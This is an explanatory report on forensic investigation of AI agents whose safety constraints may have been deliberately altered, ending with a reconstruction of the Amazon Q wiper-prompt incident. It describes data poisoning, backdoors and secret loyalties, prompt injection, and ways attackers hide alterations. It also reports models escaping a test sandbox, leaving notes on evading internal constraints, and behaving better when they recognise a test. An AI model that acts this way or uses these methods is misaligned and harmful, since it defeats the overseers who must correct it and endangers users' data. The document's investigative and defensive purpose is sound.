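# Investigating whether an AI agent's constraints were deliberately altered to cause harm

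## What can be altered in an AI agent, and who could alter it

An AI agent is an AI system that plans how to reach a goal, carries out the plan over several steps and acts on its surroundings with little or no human oversight, for example by creating files, using websites or passing tasks to other agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives a similar definition. Companies use agents to write software, do research and answer customers, and some agents have done harm. Investigators of such a case have to ask whether somebody changed the agent to make it cause that harm.

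A deliberate alteration is a change that someone makes to an AI system in order to make it act harmfully, whether or not they had permission to make changes. The usual target is the agent's safety constraints, which are everything meant to stop it from acting harmfully: the refusals and values it acquired in training, its written instructions, its permissions and its filters.

The harm an agent causes seldom shows whether someone deliberately altered its constraints. If an agent emails a customer database to a stranger, an employee may have retrained the model to do this, an incoming message may have contained hidden instructions, the user may have asked for it, or somebody may have given the agent access to the wrong folder. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs to know what parts the agent has, who can alter each one, and what traces a change would leave.

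### How an agent is put together

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large neural network. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes such a network as layers of connected units, where the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. Together, the weights determine how the model turns input into output. They are set by training, which adjusts them when the model makes mistakes, and not written by a programmer. Nobody can therefore open the file and look up a rule against deleting backups, as they could in ordinary source code.

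Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the developer runs billions or trillions of examples through the model, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, the model learns to follow instructions, and to refuse some of them, from example answers and from rewards and penalties for its outputs. During training, developers save checkpoints, which are copies of the model's weights at one moment.

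A model by itself only produces output. The operator, the company that offers the agent, adds a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that come before every conversation. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions, and so makes it an agent. *SIA* (2026), a paper on AI that improves its own weights and scaffold, counts the system prompt as part of the scaffold, whereas *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists the two separately. Separating them is more useful for an investigation because the people who can edit the prompt are often not the people who can edit the code. The serving software runs beneath all this, loading the weights and passing inputs and outputs back and forth.

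### Where a change can go, and what it leaves behind

In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes attackers who control some of the training data, those who can modify the weights, those who control documents or web pages that the model will read, and those who can only send it queries. The first two change the agent itself, while the others normally change only its input. An employee who edits the system prompt doesn't fit well into any of these categories, so this section goes through the agent part by part.

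Pre-training data is the part of an AI agent that a complete outsider can most easily alter. Much of it comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish text and wait for developers to collect it. Some datasets are lists of web addresses, and NIST notes that an attacker may be able to buy some of the domains and put new content on them. Placing examples in training data so that the model learns behaviour its developer did not intend is called data poisoning. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with advanced AI systems, cites an experiment by Anthropic researchers in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present in the input, in models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. However, the attacker cannot control whether the text survives the developer's filters or has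 the intended effect. If the developer kept a copy of the dataset, investigators can still find the text there, and a good provenance record (a record of where data, code or weights came from and what people did to them) gives its source and date, but the finished weights show no obvious sign of the poisoning.

Most post-training data is private, so poisoning it or changing the rewards generally takes an insider or an intruder with an insider's access. However, some developers train on users' ratings, and Banerjee and Aarne point out that a group of users could prompt a model to give bad answers and then reward them with a thumbs-up. An insider is more likely to succeed than an outsider who plants poisoned text on a website, because the insider can read the filtering code and write examples that pass it. Investigators can look for traces in the dataset files, the reward code, the settings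 of the training run and, if the developer keeps one, the change log for the new model version. Crude poisoning leaves the trigger in the data in plain text, but some newer methods don't.

Anyone with write access to the stored weights can edit them, train them further or replace the whole file. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, so altering a copy requires no break-in, and NIST adds that even the fine-tuning services some developers offer customers can be enough to remove refusals. The sources differ on how visible such changes are. RAND's *Model Manipulation* warns of misbehaviour that is hard to detect, while Banerjee and Aarne think direct edits leave clear signs, since weights set to zero are easy to see and random noise causes a sudden drop in performance against the logged checkpoints. Both can be right, because Banerjee and Aarne are describing crude edits. They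 worry more about a swap, in which an attacker trains a poisoned model elsewhere and puts it in place of the real one. The standard check is to compute a hash, a short fingerprint of a file that changes if any part of the file does, and compare it with the hash of an earlier or approved version. A mismatch proves that the file is different but doesn't show what the difference does. The check is of little use during training, when the weights are changing anyway.

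Someone can change the system prompt without knowing any machine learning. They only need permission to edit the text, or the password of someone who has that permission. In May 2025 a single edit of this kind led xAI's chatbot Grok to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Such an edit should appear in the prompt's version history, if there is one, and in any log of the complete input the model received. Banerjee and Aarne mention in a footnote that a new system prompt could also contain the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. The prompt might then look harmless to a reviewer, and the model might look harmless in tests that don't include the trigger.

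The scaffold can be altered in more places than any other part of the agent. It holds the permissions, the tools, the agent's memory and often instruction files that the agent reads before it starts work. The operator's programmers, the supplier of a third-party tool and sometimes the user can change it. Ezell and colleagues describe innocuous-looking tools whose descriptions contain instructions to send data to an attacker. Changes normally leave traces in the code history, settings, tool versions and logs of each component. Changes to memory are harder to trace, because the agent itself may write to it as it works, with no review and no named author. The scaffold also includes filters, many of which are trained models that somebody could tamper with. The LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put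 a backdoor into one such filter.

The remaining target is the serving software. RAND lists the execution environment among the things an attacker can alter, and stolen credentials, weak isolation, insiders and tampered builds among the ways in. A change to this software could send some requests to a different model or skip a filter. It would show in build and deployment records and in the software's hashes, but the hash of the weights would still match.

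### Kinds of alteration

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model into sabotage and subversion. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run, and ordinary performance tests tend to reveal it. Subversion puts a harmful behaviour into the model so that the model itself advances the attacker's interests. They distinguish three forms of subversion.

- Systematic ideological bias is a slant that runs through everything the model produces on a subject. They find it the least worrying form, since an evaluator can uncover it by asking about the subject many times.
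- A basic backdoor, which waits for its trigger, is harder to find. They judge it already feasible.
- A sophisticated secret loyalty needs no trigger. The model schemes on its own initiative for whoever planted the loyalty, in whatever situation it meets. In their judgement current models lack the intelligence, situational awareness and agency for this, though models may acquire them in the near future.

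"Secret loyalty" now usually means any hidden disposition to advance the interests of a particular person or group, called the principal. The LessWrong post describes such loyalties along two dimensions: how often the loyalty is active, and how freely the model chooses what to do about it. A basic backdoor is narrow on both, while Banerjee and Aarne's sophisticated loyalty is broad on both. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built models between these extremes that favoured a principal under specific conditions. These were model organisms, which researchers deliberately give a known flaw to test detection methods. Black-box auditing, which uses only a model's inputs and outputs, failed to distinguish them from ordinary models under realistic conditions. (White-box testing can also use the weights and the activations, the intermediate values a model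 computes while processing an input.) It is still an open question whether anyone can build the broad kind with current methods.

Banerjee and Aarne also note that the same method may plant either a backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. Their verdict will therefore not hold for long as models improve. In July 2026, Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* described an unreleased OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to keep its test results private, hacked its way onto the internet and published them. The incident makes models' lack of agency less reassuring, though it is not evidence that the model was loyal to anyone.

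Someone who only switches off a filter or trains away refusals has neither degraded the model's abilities nor given it a purpose, so the classification doesn't cover this common case. NIST categorizes it as misuse enablement, which an investigator should keep in mind as a third kind of alteration.

### Who could do it

Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications that could compromise a system's behaviour, so an authorised change can still violate integrity if it is secret. For example, a chief executive might order engineers to make a model favour the company's interests and to tell nobody. Every edit would be approved and properly logged, but the change would still be secret. A slant that the developer publishes in the model's specification is not secret in this sense, but it can still be a deliberate alteration if its purpose is harm. An engineer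 who skips the approval process to fix a bug has made an unauthorised change, but not one intended to cause harm. An investigation therefore has to establish separately whether a change was authorised, whether it was secret, and what its purpose was.

Their list of four likely actors begins with nation-states, which have large budgets and a record of sabotaging industrial and nuclear programmes. Insiders, whom they rate as moderately likely, may be foreign recruits, ideologues or people with a grievance. This group includes both executives and the junior engineers who handle training data and weights every day. The authors think executives deserve particular scrutiny because a senior leader can often override security controls, can pass off unusual access as business need and may influence the internal review. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper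 for the machine-learning conference ICML, also lists a company executive as a possible principal.

The third entry is misaligned AI agents, systems whose goals departed from their developers' intentions during training and which might tamper with the training of their successors. Banerjee and Aarne thought current models were probably not capable of this. But AI systems now have the opportunity, since they write much of the code inside AI companies. Transformer relays a Reuters report that an OpenAI model left notes, apparently for future versions of itself, on how agents could get free of internal constraints. An investigator may therefore find that an AI system, rather than a person, made a suspicious change. The last entry is terrorist organisations, which Banerjee and Aarne expect to manage little beyond crude poisoning of public data.

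The list was written for developers of the most advanced models, and it fits them better than it fits agents in general. It leaves out profit-seeking criminals on the ground that poisoning a model is a lot of work for little money. That is reasonable for training data but much less so for a tool or an instruction file, which takes little work to alter, and the agent may have access to a bank account. The paper's one example of an attack outside the laboratory is text that allowed users to bypass the safety training of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1. It was the work of a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator, who belongs to none of the four groups.

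### Explanations that compete with deliberate alteration

Most harmful acts by agents probably have more ordinary causes than deliberate alteration, such as configuration errors. An agent may have more permissions than its task needs, or its scaffold may not pass on error messages. Ezell and colleagues mention an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unintended system changes and left the machine unusable.

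Training can also have side effects. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users. The company suggested that changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination. A few months later, users found that Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some political questions. From outside, this looks much like a secret loyalty, but xAI said it was unintended and attributed it to the model's information about its own origin. In the extreme case, called emergent misalignment, training produces harmful goals that nobody intended.

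Prompt injection is hostile text that the agent reads during a task and treats as an instruction. It works because, as NIST explains, data and instructions reach a language model through the same channel. EchoLeak, a flaw that researchers reported in Microsoft 365 Copilot, allowed an email with hidden instructions to extract confidential data without any action by the user. The attacker acts deliberately, but changes what the agent reads rather than the agent itself. This distinction is less clear when the hostile text stays in the agent's memory or document store, because the next task then starts with an altered agent. In ordinary misuse, a user asks for something harmful, perhaps in a form designed to get around the refusals, and the agent complies.

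When an agent's safeguards are missing, the hardest alternative explanation to rule out is a legitimate test. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that models running without guardrails, including a version of GPT-5.6 Sol, had escaped from an isolated environment during a test of their hacking skills and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosted the answers. OpenAI had deliberately run the models without safeguards to measure what they could do. Such evaluations commonly use variants without the usual refusals, so finding one is weak evidence of malicious alteration. However, a malicious insider could also use a variant made for testing.

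Ezell and colleagues match causes to the records that can reveal them. Change logs and system documents are evidence about how the agent was built. User prompts and outside text are evidence about the circumstances of the task, and the model's reasoning and actions are evidence about both. The last column of the table draws on their scheme.

| Explanation | Did somebody change the agent? | Did anybody intend harm? | Records most likely to show it |
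|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate alteration | Yes, in one or more parts | Yes, whoever made or ordered the change | Change logs, access logs, provenance records, hashes |
| Configuration error | Yes, or the fault was there from the start | No | Settings, permissions, scaffold logs, tool errors |
| Side effect of training | Yes, through training | No | Training data and rewards, change log of the model version, earlier checkpoints |
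| Prompt injection | No, unless the text persists in memory | Yes, a third party | Complete log of outside text the model received, its reasoning and actions |
| Misuse by a user | No | Usually the user | User prompts, session records |
| Safeguards removed for a test | Yes, with permission | No | Test plan, approvals, record of which version ran and where |

More than one row can apply to the same incident. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the end of a chain of causes, and a deliberate alteration may be only one of them. For example, an insider could remove a filter in March, and in June a stranger's email could cause damage that the filter would have prevented.

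## Preserving the evidence and finding which part caused the act

Suppose an agent has just emailed a customer database to a stranger. The quickest way for the engineers on duty to prevent a repeat is usually to restore last week's version. That may stop the harm, but it also overwrites the system an investigator would have to examine, so the engineers have to copy that system first.

### What to save before anyone repairs the system

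An operator can stop an agent by revoking its passwords, disconnecting its tools or cutting off its traffic, all of which leave its software unchanged. Switching the machine off is riskier, because anything held only in working memory disappears.

The investigator needs enough material to read what happened and to run the same task again. Most of the following items come from Ezell and colleagues, who list what developers should keep:

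- The full transcript, meaning everything that went into the model and came out of it: the user's requests, each page or email the agent read, the model's written reasoning, and every tool call with its result. Each part of the scaffold should have its own log as well, so that an investigator can see what it contributed.
- The exact weights, with a hash computed when the copy is made.
- The system prompt, scaffold code, filters and permissions as they stood on the day, with their version histories.
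- The agent's memory files and document store.
- The sampling settings, mainly the temperature (how much chance enters the choice of each word) and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices), along with the versions of all the software.
- The state of each tool before, during and after the task, such as the contents of a shopping cart.
- The access logs, which show who opened or edited any of these things.

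Logs of this kind can still omit what people did. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight, which a list of inputs, outputs and tool calls doesn't record. If an employee clicked "approve" on the email, the investigator needs to know which employee did so and what the screen showed.

Investigators need a copy of the weights themselves, because training again on the same data would produce a similar model but not the same one. Schneider and Breitinger (2020) point out in *Towards AI Forensics* that training starts from random numbers, takes examples in random order and runs on hardware that doesn't always give identical results. If another company hosts the model, the operator can't copy the weights and has to ask that company to keep the exact version. The model's public name may not identify that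 version, since a supplier can update the model without changing its name.

Requests to preserve logs are urgent because developers may not keep the logs for long. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers agreements under which they stored nothing unless the law required it. Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers keep complete logs for an initial period and extend that period when an investigation begins. They suggest longer periods for some agents, such as those that make purchases or help with financial decisions.

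### What a rollback destroys

A rollback usually restores earlier versions of several parts at once. If the harm then stops, the engineers know that something in the discarded version contributed to it, but they don't know which part, and they may no longer have the parts they would need to examine to find out. Prompts and code often survive in a version history, but settings changed by hand on the live server and notes the agent wrote to its memory may be lost.

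A guilty person can hide an alteration by resetting the system. Schneider and Breitinger describe AI systems that are "malicious by design", meaning that someone built or changed them as tools for a harmful act. In their example, an attacker buys a delivery drone, alters its objective so that it drops its load on a person, and then resets it. Anyone who seizes the drone afterwards finds an ordinary delivery drone. An honest engineer's rollback also removes the alteration, so an insider who altered an agent has a plausible excuse for ordering one.

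Automatic repair could make the loss of evidence routine. *AIR* (2026) describes a system that detects an unsafe act by an agent, contains it, restores the environment and writes a rule to prevent it from happening again. The researchers tested the system on coding agents, computer-use agents and agents that act in a physical environment. Their five measures covered detection, repair and prevention, but not whether the evidence survived. A tool like this ought to copy the environment before restoring it.

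Patches raise the same problem. Microsoft fixed EchoLeak, an email flaw in Copilot, but the public advisories left out the details that would show why the agent complied. Ezell and colleagues say a proper diagnosis would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning and outputs, and the change logs for both the original defences and the patch.

### The EU rules on logs and on altering a system

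The EU's AI Act sets minimum duties on these points, but only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for listed uses such as biometrics (Annex III) and systems that form part of regulated products (Annex I). A coding agent that deletes a company's backups would usually fall outside both groups. An amending regulation of July 2026, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed several of the duties but did not reword the articles in the table.

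| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime | 2 December 2027 (Annex III), 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| 19 | The provider, normally the developer, keeps those logs for at least six months | Same dates |
| 26(6) | The deployer, the organisation using the system, keeps them for at least six months | Same dates |
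| 73 | The provider reports serious incidents, and tells the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect later findings | 2 August 2026, with little effect before the dates above |

These duties would preserve only part of what an investigator needs. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*, logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, but the article lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification and doesn't mention prompts, weights or memory files. Under *Article 26*, as given by artificialintelligenceact.eu and Mishcon de Reya, the company has to keep only the logs under its own control. Six months is also short for this kind of case. If an insider planted a backdoor a year before its trigger appeared, the company could lawfully have deleted the logs from when it was planted.

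The European Commission's *Article 73* comes closest to a rule against repairing a system too early. It gives a provider up to 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if somebody has died, and 2 for a widespread infringement or, as the law firm Latham & Watkins summarises it, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. Paragraph 6 then requires the provider to investigate and take corrective action. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not investigate in a way that alters the system and may affect a later evaluation of the causes.

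Under the ban, a provider only has to inform the authorities and needn't wait for permission. The ban covers alterations made as part of an investigation, and it appears in a paragraph about the time after the report, so it doesn't clearly cover an emergency rollback on the first day. The Commission was due to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025 and issued a draft that September. According to Latham & Watkins, the draft forbids making changes during the investigation that could affect the analysis without notifying the authorities. It's still unclear whether the ban applies in the first hours.

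Holistic AI's *Article 113* shows that the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, so it has applied since 2 August 2026. However, the rules that decide which systems are high-risk are in the postponed sections, so the Article 73 duty probably does not clearly apply to any system before December 2027. A system already in use on the relevant date generally comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

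The amendment also lets the Commission's AI Office order a company that develops both a general-purpose model and the system built on it to keep all data and documents needed to assess compliance. This power may matter more for agents. The Office will receive most incident reports about such systems. An order could cover the prompts and weights that Article 12 leaves out, but it can only protect what still exists when the Office learns of the case.

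### Replaying the task with one part replaced

Once the copies are safe, an investigator can look for the part that caused the act by running the task again. The idea is older than language-model agents. Schneider and Breitinger proposed testing a suspect system on data related to the incident and comparing how likely it and other models were to make the observed decisions. In a later version, *Towards AI forensics* (2023), they imagined a drone that films football matches and attacks one player, whom it recognises by her shirt number. Investigators could ask the players to re-enact the scene to get suitable footage. The cases were fictitious, and the systems were image classifiers.

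Edwards, McCullough and colleagues proposed "AI model ballistics", a branch of AI forensics inspired by the forensic study of firearms, in *On Exploring the Sub-domain of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Model Forensics* (2022). Ezell and colleagues applied the idea of reconstruction to agents, and note that reconstructing an incident may require the same model version and runtime environment. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) calls incident analysis "nascent" in AI safety. It cites work by Mylius in which language models read incident reports and suggested possible causes, but an investigator still has to test these suggestions.

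The test is an ordinary controlled experiment.

1. Rebuild the agent from the saved copies in an isolated environment. Stand-in tools return the saved results and can't send anything to the outside world.
2. Write down what counts as the harmful act, for example sending any customer record to an outside address, and decide how many replays to run. People who judge the transcripts shouldn't know which version produced them.
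3. Replay the task with the suspect system unchanged. This shows how often the act recurs. If it never does, replacing parts will reveal nothing.
4. Replace one part with its reference version, an earlier or approved one, and leave everything else alone. Run the same number of replays, then put the suspect part back and replace another. The candidates are the text the agent read, the system prompt, the scaffold and the weights.
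5. Do the reverse for any part whose replacement removed the act: put the suspect part alone into a system that is otherwise the reference version, and see whether the act returns.

An email has no approved earlier version, so the investigator can use a copy with the suspicious passage removed or replaced by harmless text of the same length. Using older weights requires more caution, since an older model may fail to send the database only because it is too weak to finish the task. The investigator should therefore also check whether it completes the harmless parts.

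| What removes the harmful act | What this suggests | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing only the text the agent read | Prompt injection, or misleading information | Whether an earlier version of the agent resisted the same text |
| Replacing only the system prompt | The prompt caused the act | Which sentence did it, by removing a few lines at a time |
| Replacing only the scaffold | A changed tool, permission or filter | Each component separately |
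| Replacing only the weights | Something the model learned, or a swapped file | Versions between the old weights and the new |
| Replacing either the prompt or the weights | The two work together, perhaps as trigger and backdoor | All four combinations of old and new |
| No single replacement, but all of them together | At least two parts can each produce the act | Pairs of parts, starting from the reference system |

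The fifth row matters because a tester who tries only the prompt will find that restoring the old one stops the harm, and may then miss a backdoor in the weights. More than one replacement can also work when nobody planted a trigger. If a stranger's hostile email did damage only because an insider had removed a filter, either deleting the hostile passage or restoring the filter stops the harm. The email and the filter's removal were both necessary, and the replay can't show which person is more to blame. It doesn't show intent either, since a careless edit to a prompt can produce the same pattern as a malicious one.

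A replay can begin at the start of the task or just before the harmful act, with the saved transcript supplied up to that point. Starting late takes less compute and reproduces the act more often, because the transcript already contains the unlikely steps that led to it. But it can miss a cause that acted earlier. If the suspect prompt made the agent open the customer database, swapping the prompt one step before the agent sends the email may change nothing.

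### Why one replay is not enough

A language model normally picks each word at random from a range of likely ones, so the same agent can do the same task differently each time. Fixing the random seed helps only a little, because small differences in how the hardware carries out the calculations can still change a word. Replacing a part of the agent also changes the model's input or its calculations, so the same random numbers may produce different words. If the suspect agent commits the harmful act in 4.5% of replays, someone who swaps the prompt, runs the task once and sees no harm has learned almost nothing, because the unchanged agent would not have committed the act 95.5% of the time.

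Now suppose the investigator runs 200 replays with the suspect prompt and gets 9 harmful acts, then 200 with the old prompt and gets none. If the prompt made no difference, the nine harmful replays would be scattered at random among the 400. The first would have a 200 in 400 chance of falling in the suspect group, the next 199 in 399, and so on. The chance that all nine fall there is

(200/400) × (199/399) × … × (192/392) ≈ 0.0018.

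An equally lopsided result in the other direction would have been just as surprising, so the usual two-sided figure is twice this, about 0.0036, or one in 280. This calculation is Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts because it doesn't rely on an approximation. With only 3 harmful acts against none, the figure would have been 0.25, and the investigator couldn't have ruled out luck. If each group has 200 replays and none are harmful under the old prompt, the other group needs at least 6 harmful acts for the figure to fall below the customary 5% threshold.

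Testing several parts makes it more likely that at least one will appear to matter by chance. A simple correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so testing four parts lowers it from 5% to 1.25%. The nine acts meet this stricter threshold, but six or seven would not. The calculation also assumes that the two groups differ only in the prompt. If all the suspect replays ran on Monday and all the others on Tuesday, a tool that changed overnight could explain the result, so it's better to alternate between the two groups.

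Even 0 harmful acts in 200 replays doesn't show that the old prompt is safe. If the true rate of harm is 1%, the chance of 300 harmless replays in a row is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so 300 harmless replays can't rule out a rate of about 1% at the usual 95% confidence. In general, when no replay is harmful, the upper limit on the true rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of replays, which statisticians call the rule of three. For the old prompt's 200 replays, the limit is 1.5%. An agent that does such a task 10,000 times a day could therefore cause harm 150 times a day and still show none in 200 replays.

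The same arithmetic applies to the suspect system. Investigators look into an incident because something went wrong, perhaps only once in a very large number of tasks. If the true rate is one in 10,000, 200 replays have only a 2% chance of showing the act even once, so not seeing it in those replays is no reason to clear the agent. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30,000 replays.

### When the act does not come back

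A replay may fail to reproduce the act because the act is rare, but also because the environment has changed. If a website no longer carries the hostile text, investigators have to use the saved copy. This works until the agent takes a different path and requests a page that nobody saved. If the agent's memory file is gone, the replayed agent starts without notes that may have shaped what it did. The supplier may also have withdrawn the model.

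Privacy measures can also remove the cause. Ezell and colleagues sensibly recommend redacting logs in incident reports and anonymising user identifiers in stored logs. But a backdoor may respond to a particular name, customer number or date, and a replay from redacted logs would leave out that trigger. Somebody therefore has to keep the original logs under restricted access, and the investigator should set the isolated environment's clock to the day of the incident.

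A capable model may also recognise the replay as a test, for example from invented company names or a date that doesn't fit the emails, and behave better than it did in real use. If this happens with both prompts, the harmful acts disappear from both groups and the investigator learns nothing about the cause. It is worse if only one prompt makes the setting look artificial, because the counts will then differ for a reason unconnected with the incident. The model is less likely to suspect a test if the replay uses real saved material instead of an invented scenario. Models sometimes mention in their written reasoning that they may be in a test, but Ezell and colleagues warn that such reasoning isn't always faithful to how the model reaches its output, so the absence of such a remark is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test.

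## Reading the record of changes to prompts, permissions and code

A replay may show that the system prompt or a tool caused the harm, but it doesn't show who changed it or when. Investigators look for this in the change history, which they can read even if they can't reproduce the harmful act. Programmers usually keep their code, and often their prompts, in a repository, which stores both current and earlier versions of files. Each saved change, called a commit, has an author's name, a time, a short message and an identifier computed from its contents.

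### From a changed line to a running agent

The usual first step is a diff, a line-by-line comparison of the suspect version with the reference version. Software marks each added, removed or changed line, so a single altered word in a long prompt is easy to find. However, the file in the repository may differ from what the model read, because the scaffold can add memory notes, user details or other files before each run. If the logs contain the complete inputs, it's safer to compare those. Permissions need the same comparison, but many are set in a cloud account and never appear in the repository.

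The investigator then has to find out how the change reached the running agent. In many teams an author submits a pull request, a proposal to add commits to the main version, and a colleague reviews it. Build records show which commits went into a release, and deployment records show when the release went live. Credential logs show which account or access token carried out each step. (A token is a string of characters that lets a program act on an account, much as a password does.)

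Some of these records are easier to fake than others. In Git, the most widely used version control system, whoever makes a commit writes its message and can set the author's name and the date. The hosting service's log of uploads is harder to forge, but it records the account rather than the person using it, so someone who uses a build system's stolen token may appear only as the build system.

Investigators then put all of this on one timeline, in one time zone, with the source of each time beside it. A prompt edit written on Monday, approved on Wednesday and put live on Friday can't have caused anything the agent did before Friday. The first harmful act complained about may not have been the first to happen, so investigators should search the logs for earlier ones before they rule out a change. A change that went live just before the first harmful act is a good candidate, but so is everything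 else in the same release.

### The instruction hidden in Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant from AWS, Amazon's cloud business. Its extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code had been installed more than 964,000 times by July 2025, according to SC Media's *Amazon Q extension for VS Code reportedly injected with ‘wiper’ prompt* (2025). 404 Media's *Hacker Plants Computer 'Wiping' Commands in Amazon's AI Coding Agent* revealed that a hacker added an instruction to the extension that month and Amazon released the altered version to users. The instruction was meant to make the assistant delete the user's files and cloud resources until the computer was almost in its factory state.

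The most precise account comes from an outsider, Michael Bargury, co-founder of the security firm Zenity, who worked out the order of events from public records. Zenity Labs' *Reconstructing a timeline for Amazon Q prompt infection* gives the times to the second. The last row of the table is from AWS's bulletin.

| Time in 2025 (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 13 July, 07:52 | A user called lkmanka58 posts an abusive complaint about Amazon Q |
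| 13 July, 19:26 | Another account, atonaamz, adds a backup file with nothing obviously wrong in it |
| 13 July, 19:41 | An Amazon automation account creates a tag, a label that points to one version of the code |
| 13 July, 20:10 | lkmanka58 puts the destructive instruction into the backup file |
| 13 July, 20:30 | lkmanka58 adds a downloader to the script that packages the extension |
| 17 July, 20:29 | Amazon releases version 1.84.0 |
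| 18 July, 23:21 | A pull request removes the downloader |
| 19 July, 03:58 | Amazon releases version 1.85.0 |
| 23 July, 14:02 | 404 Media publishes the story |
| 24 July, 01:00 | AWS publishes its first bulletin (6 PM on 23 July in Seattle) |

A diff of the main code between versions 1.83.0 and 1.84.0 shows the downloader but not the instruction. The downloader fetched the backup file through the tag and unpacked it into the extension. It did this only in builds meant for the public, so Amazon's tests would not have triggered it. A reviewer who saw the diff would have had to follow the download to find the instruction. Investigators should therefore compare the packages that users installed as well as the source code.

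The commit that added the downloader had the same message as a harmless commit by atonaamz, although the two touched different files. The attacker also waited for a Sunday, as Bargury noted in a social media post that The Stack quotes. A copied message and a download that avoids tests are hard to explain as an honest mistake, and an investigator could establish both from the commit history alone.

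The hacker claimed to have received administrator credentials "on a silver platter" after submitting a pull request. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) attributes the access to a GitHub token with overly broad permissions in the settings of CodeBuild, the AWS service that builds the extension automatically. The hacker used the token to commit code directly to the repository, and the release process automatically included that code. In a second bulletin, AWS (2025) explained that CodeBuild could run a stranger's pull request before anyone approved it, and that the hacker had used this to read the token from the build machine's memory.

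This attack didn't require anyone to change a permission, because the token was already too powerful. A comparison of the settings before and after 13 July could therefore have shown no suspicious changes. The useful evidence is how the token was used. AWS advises customers who may have had the same problem to search their Git logs for unusual activity by the credentials they gave to CodeBuild.

### Why the instruction did not run

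AWS says that version 1.84.0 carried the malicious code to users but that a syntax error stopped it from working. According to the entry in the public register of software flaws, which RedGem's *Inert Malicious script injected into Amazon Q Developer Visual Studio Code* reproduces, the injected code did start whenever a user opened the extension, but the error made its call to the Amazon Q program fail, so the agent didn't carry out the instruction. This may be why *Amazon AI coding agent hacked to inject data wiping commands* (Toulas, 2025) reports both AWS's assurance that the code would not run and other people's claims that it had run harmlessly.

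According to SC Media, the hacker said the defect was intentional and meant to test whether Amazon would admit to bad security. Investigators can't tell from the code whether this is true, because a deliberate error looks the same as a careless one.

AWS changed its account within two days. In its first bulletin, on 23 July, it described an attempted modification that had not affected any end users. In the 25 July version, it acknowledged that the code had been distributed with the extension. iTnews' *Code syntax error prevented hacked AWS AI dev extension from running* pointed out the change. Investigators should therefore keep dated copies of a company's statements, because a page updated in place may show only the latest version.

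Corey Quinn, an AWS specialist whom The Stack quotes, objected that Amazon couldn't know that nothing had happened to its customers. The instruction was for the assistant to record its deletions in a file on the user's computer, where Amazon couldn't see them. Quinn is right that AWS based its assurance on reading the code, not on checking customers' machines. But AWS published the hash of version 1.84.0, so anyone who still has a copy can confirm that it is the right file and test AWS's reading by checking whether the call fails.

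Accounts also differ on when Amazon found out. Toulas reports that security researchers alerted the company on 23 July and that it released the clean version the next day. In the GitHub records, the repair and version 1.85.0 date from 18 and 19 July, and three people reviewed the repair, which Bargury found unusual for that project. CyberInsider also gives 19 July for the replacement. The timestamps are the better evidence because GitHub's systems recorded them at the time. They suggest that someone at Amazon knew of a problem about five days before the company commented publicly. AWS did not state in its bulletin when it discovered the code.

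### What outsiders could recover after the deletions

By the time Bargury looked, somebody had deleted the tag and the hacker's complaint. He relied on GH Archive, an independent project that records public activity on GitHub, including commit identifiers. GitHub will still show a commit to anyone who has its identifier, even after the branch or tag that led to it is gone, as Bargury explains on his blog (mbgsec, 2025). This is how he recovered the file with the instruction.

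The method failed when the hacker's account disappeared along with its repositories. One of them, created on 13 June, contained experiments with logging in to AWS. Bargury knew this only because he had read the code the day before it vanished. GH Archive still showed that the user had uploaded to that repository three times, but the code was gone. An outside investigator therefore has to copy the code at once, as well as the list of events.

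Bargury also searched GH Archive for the pull request that the hacker claimed to have made in late June, and found nothing. That is weak evidence that the hacker lied, because Bargury's published query covered only one username in one repository and would have missed a request from a second account. The Stack adds that attackers who exploit this flaw can overwrite their own branch after the automatic build has run, which removes the malicious commit from the visible history.

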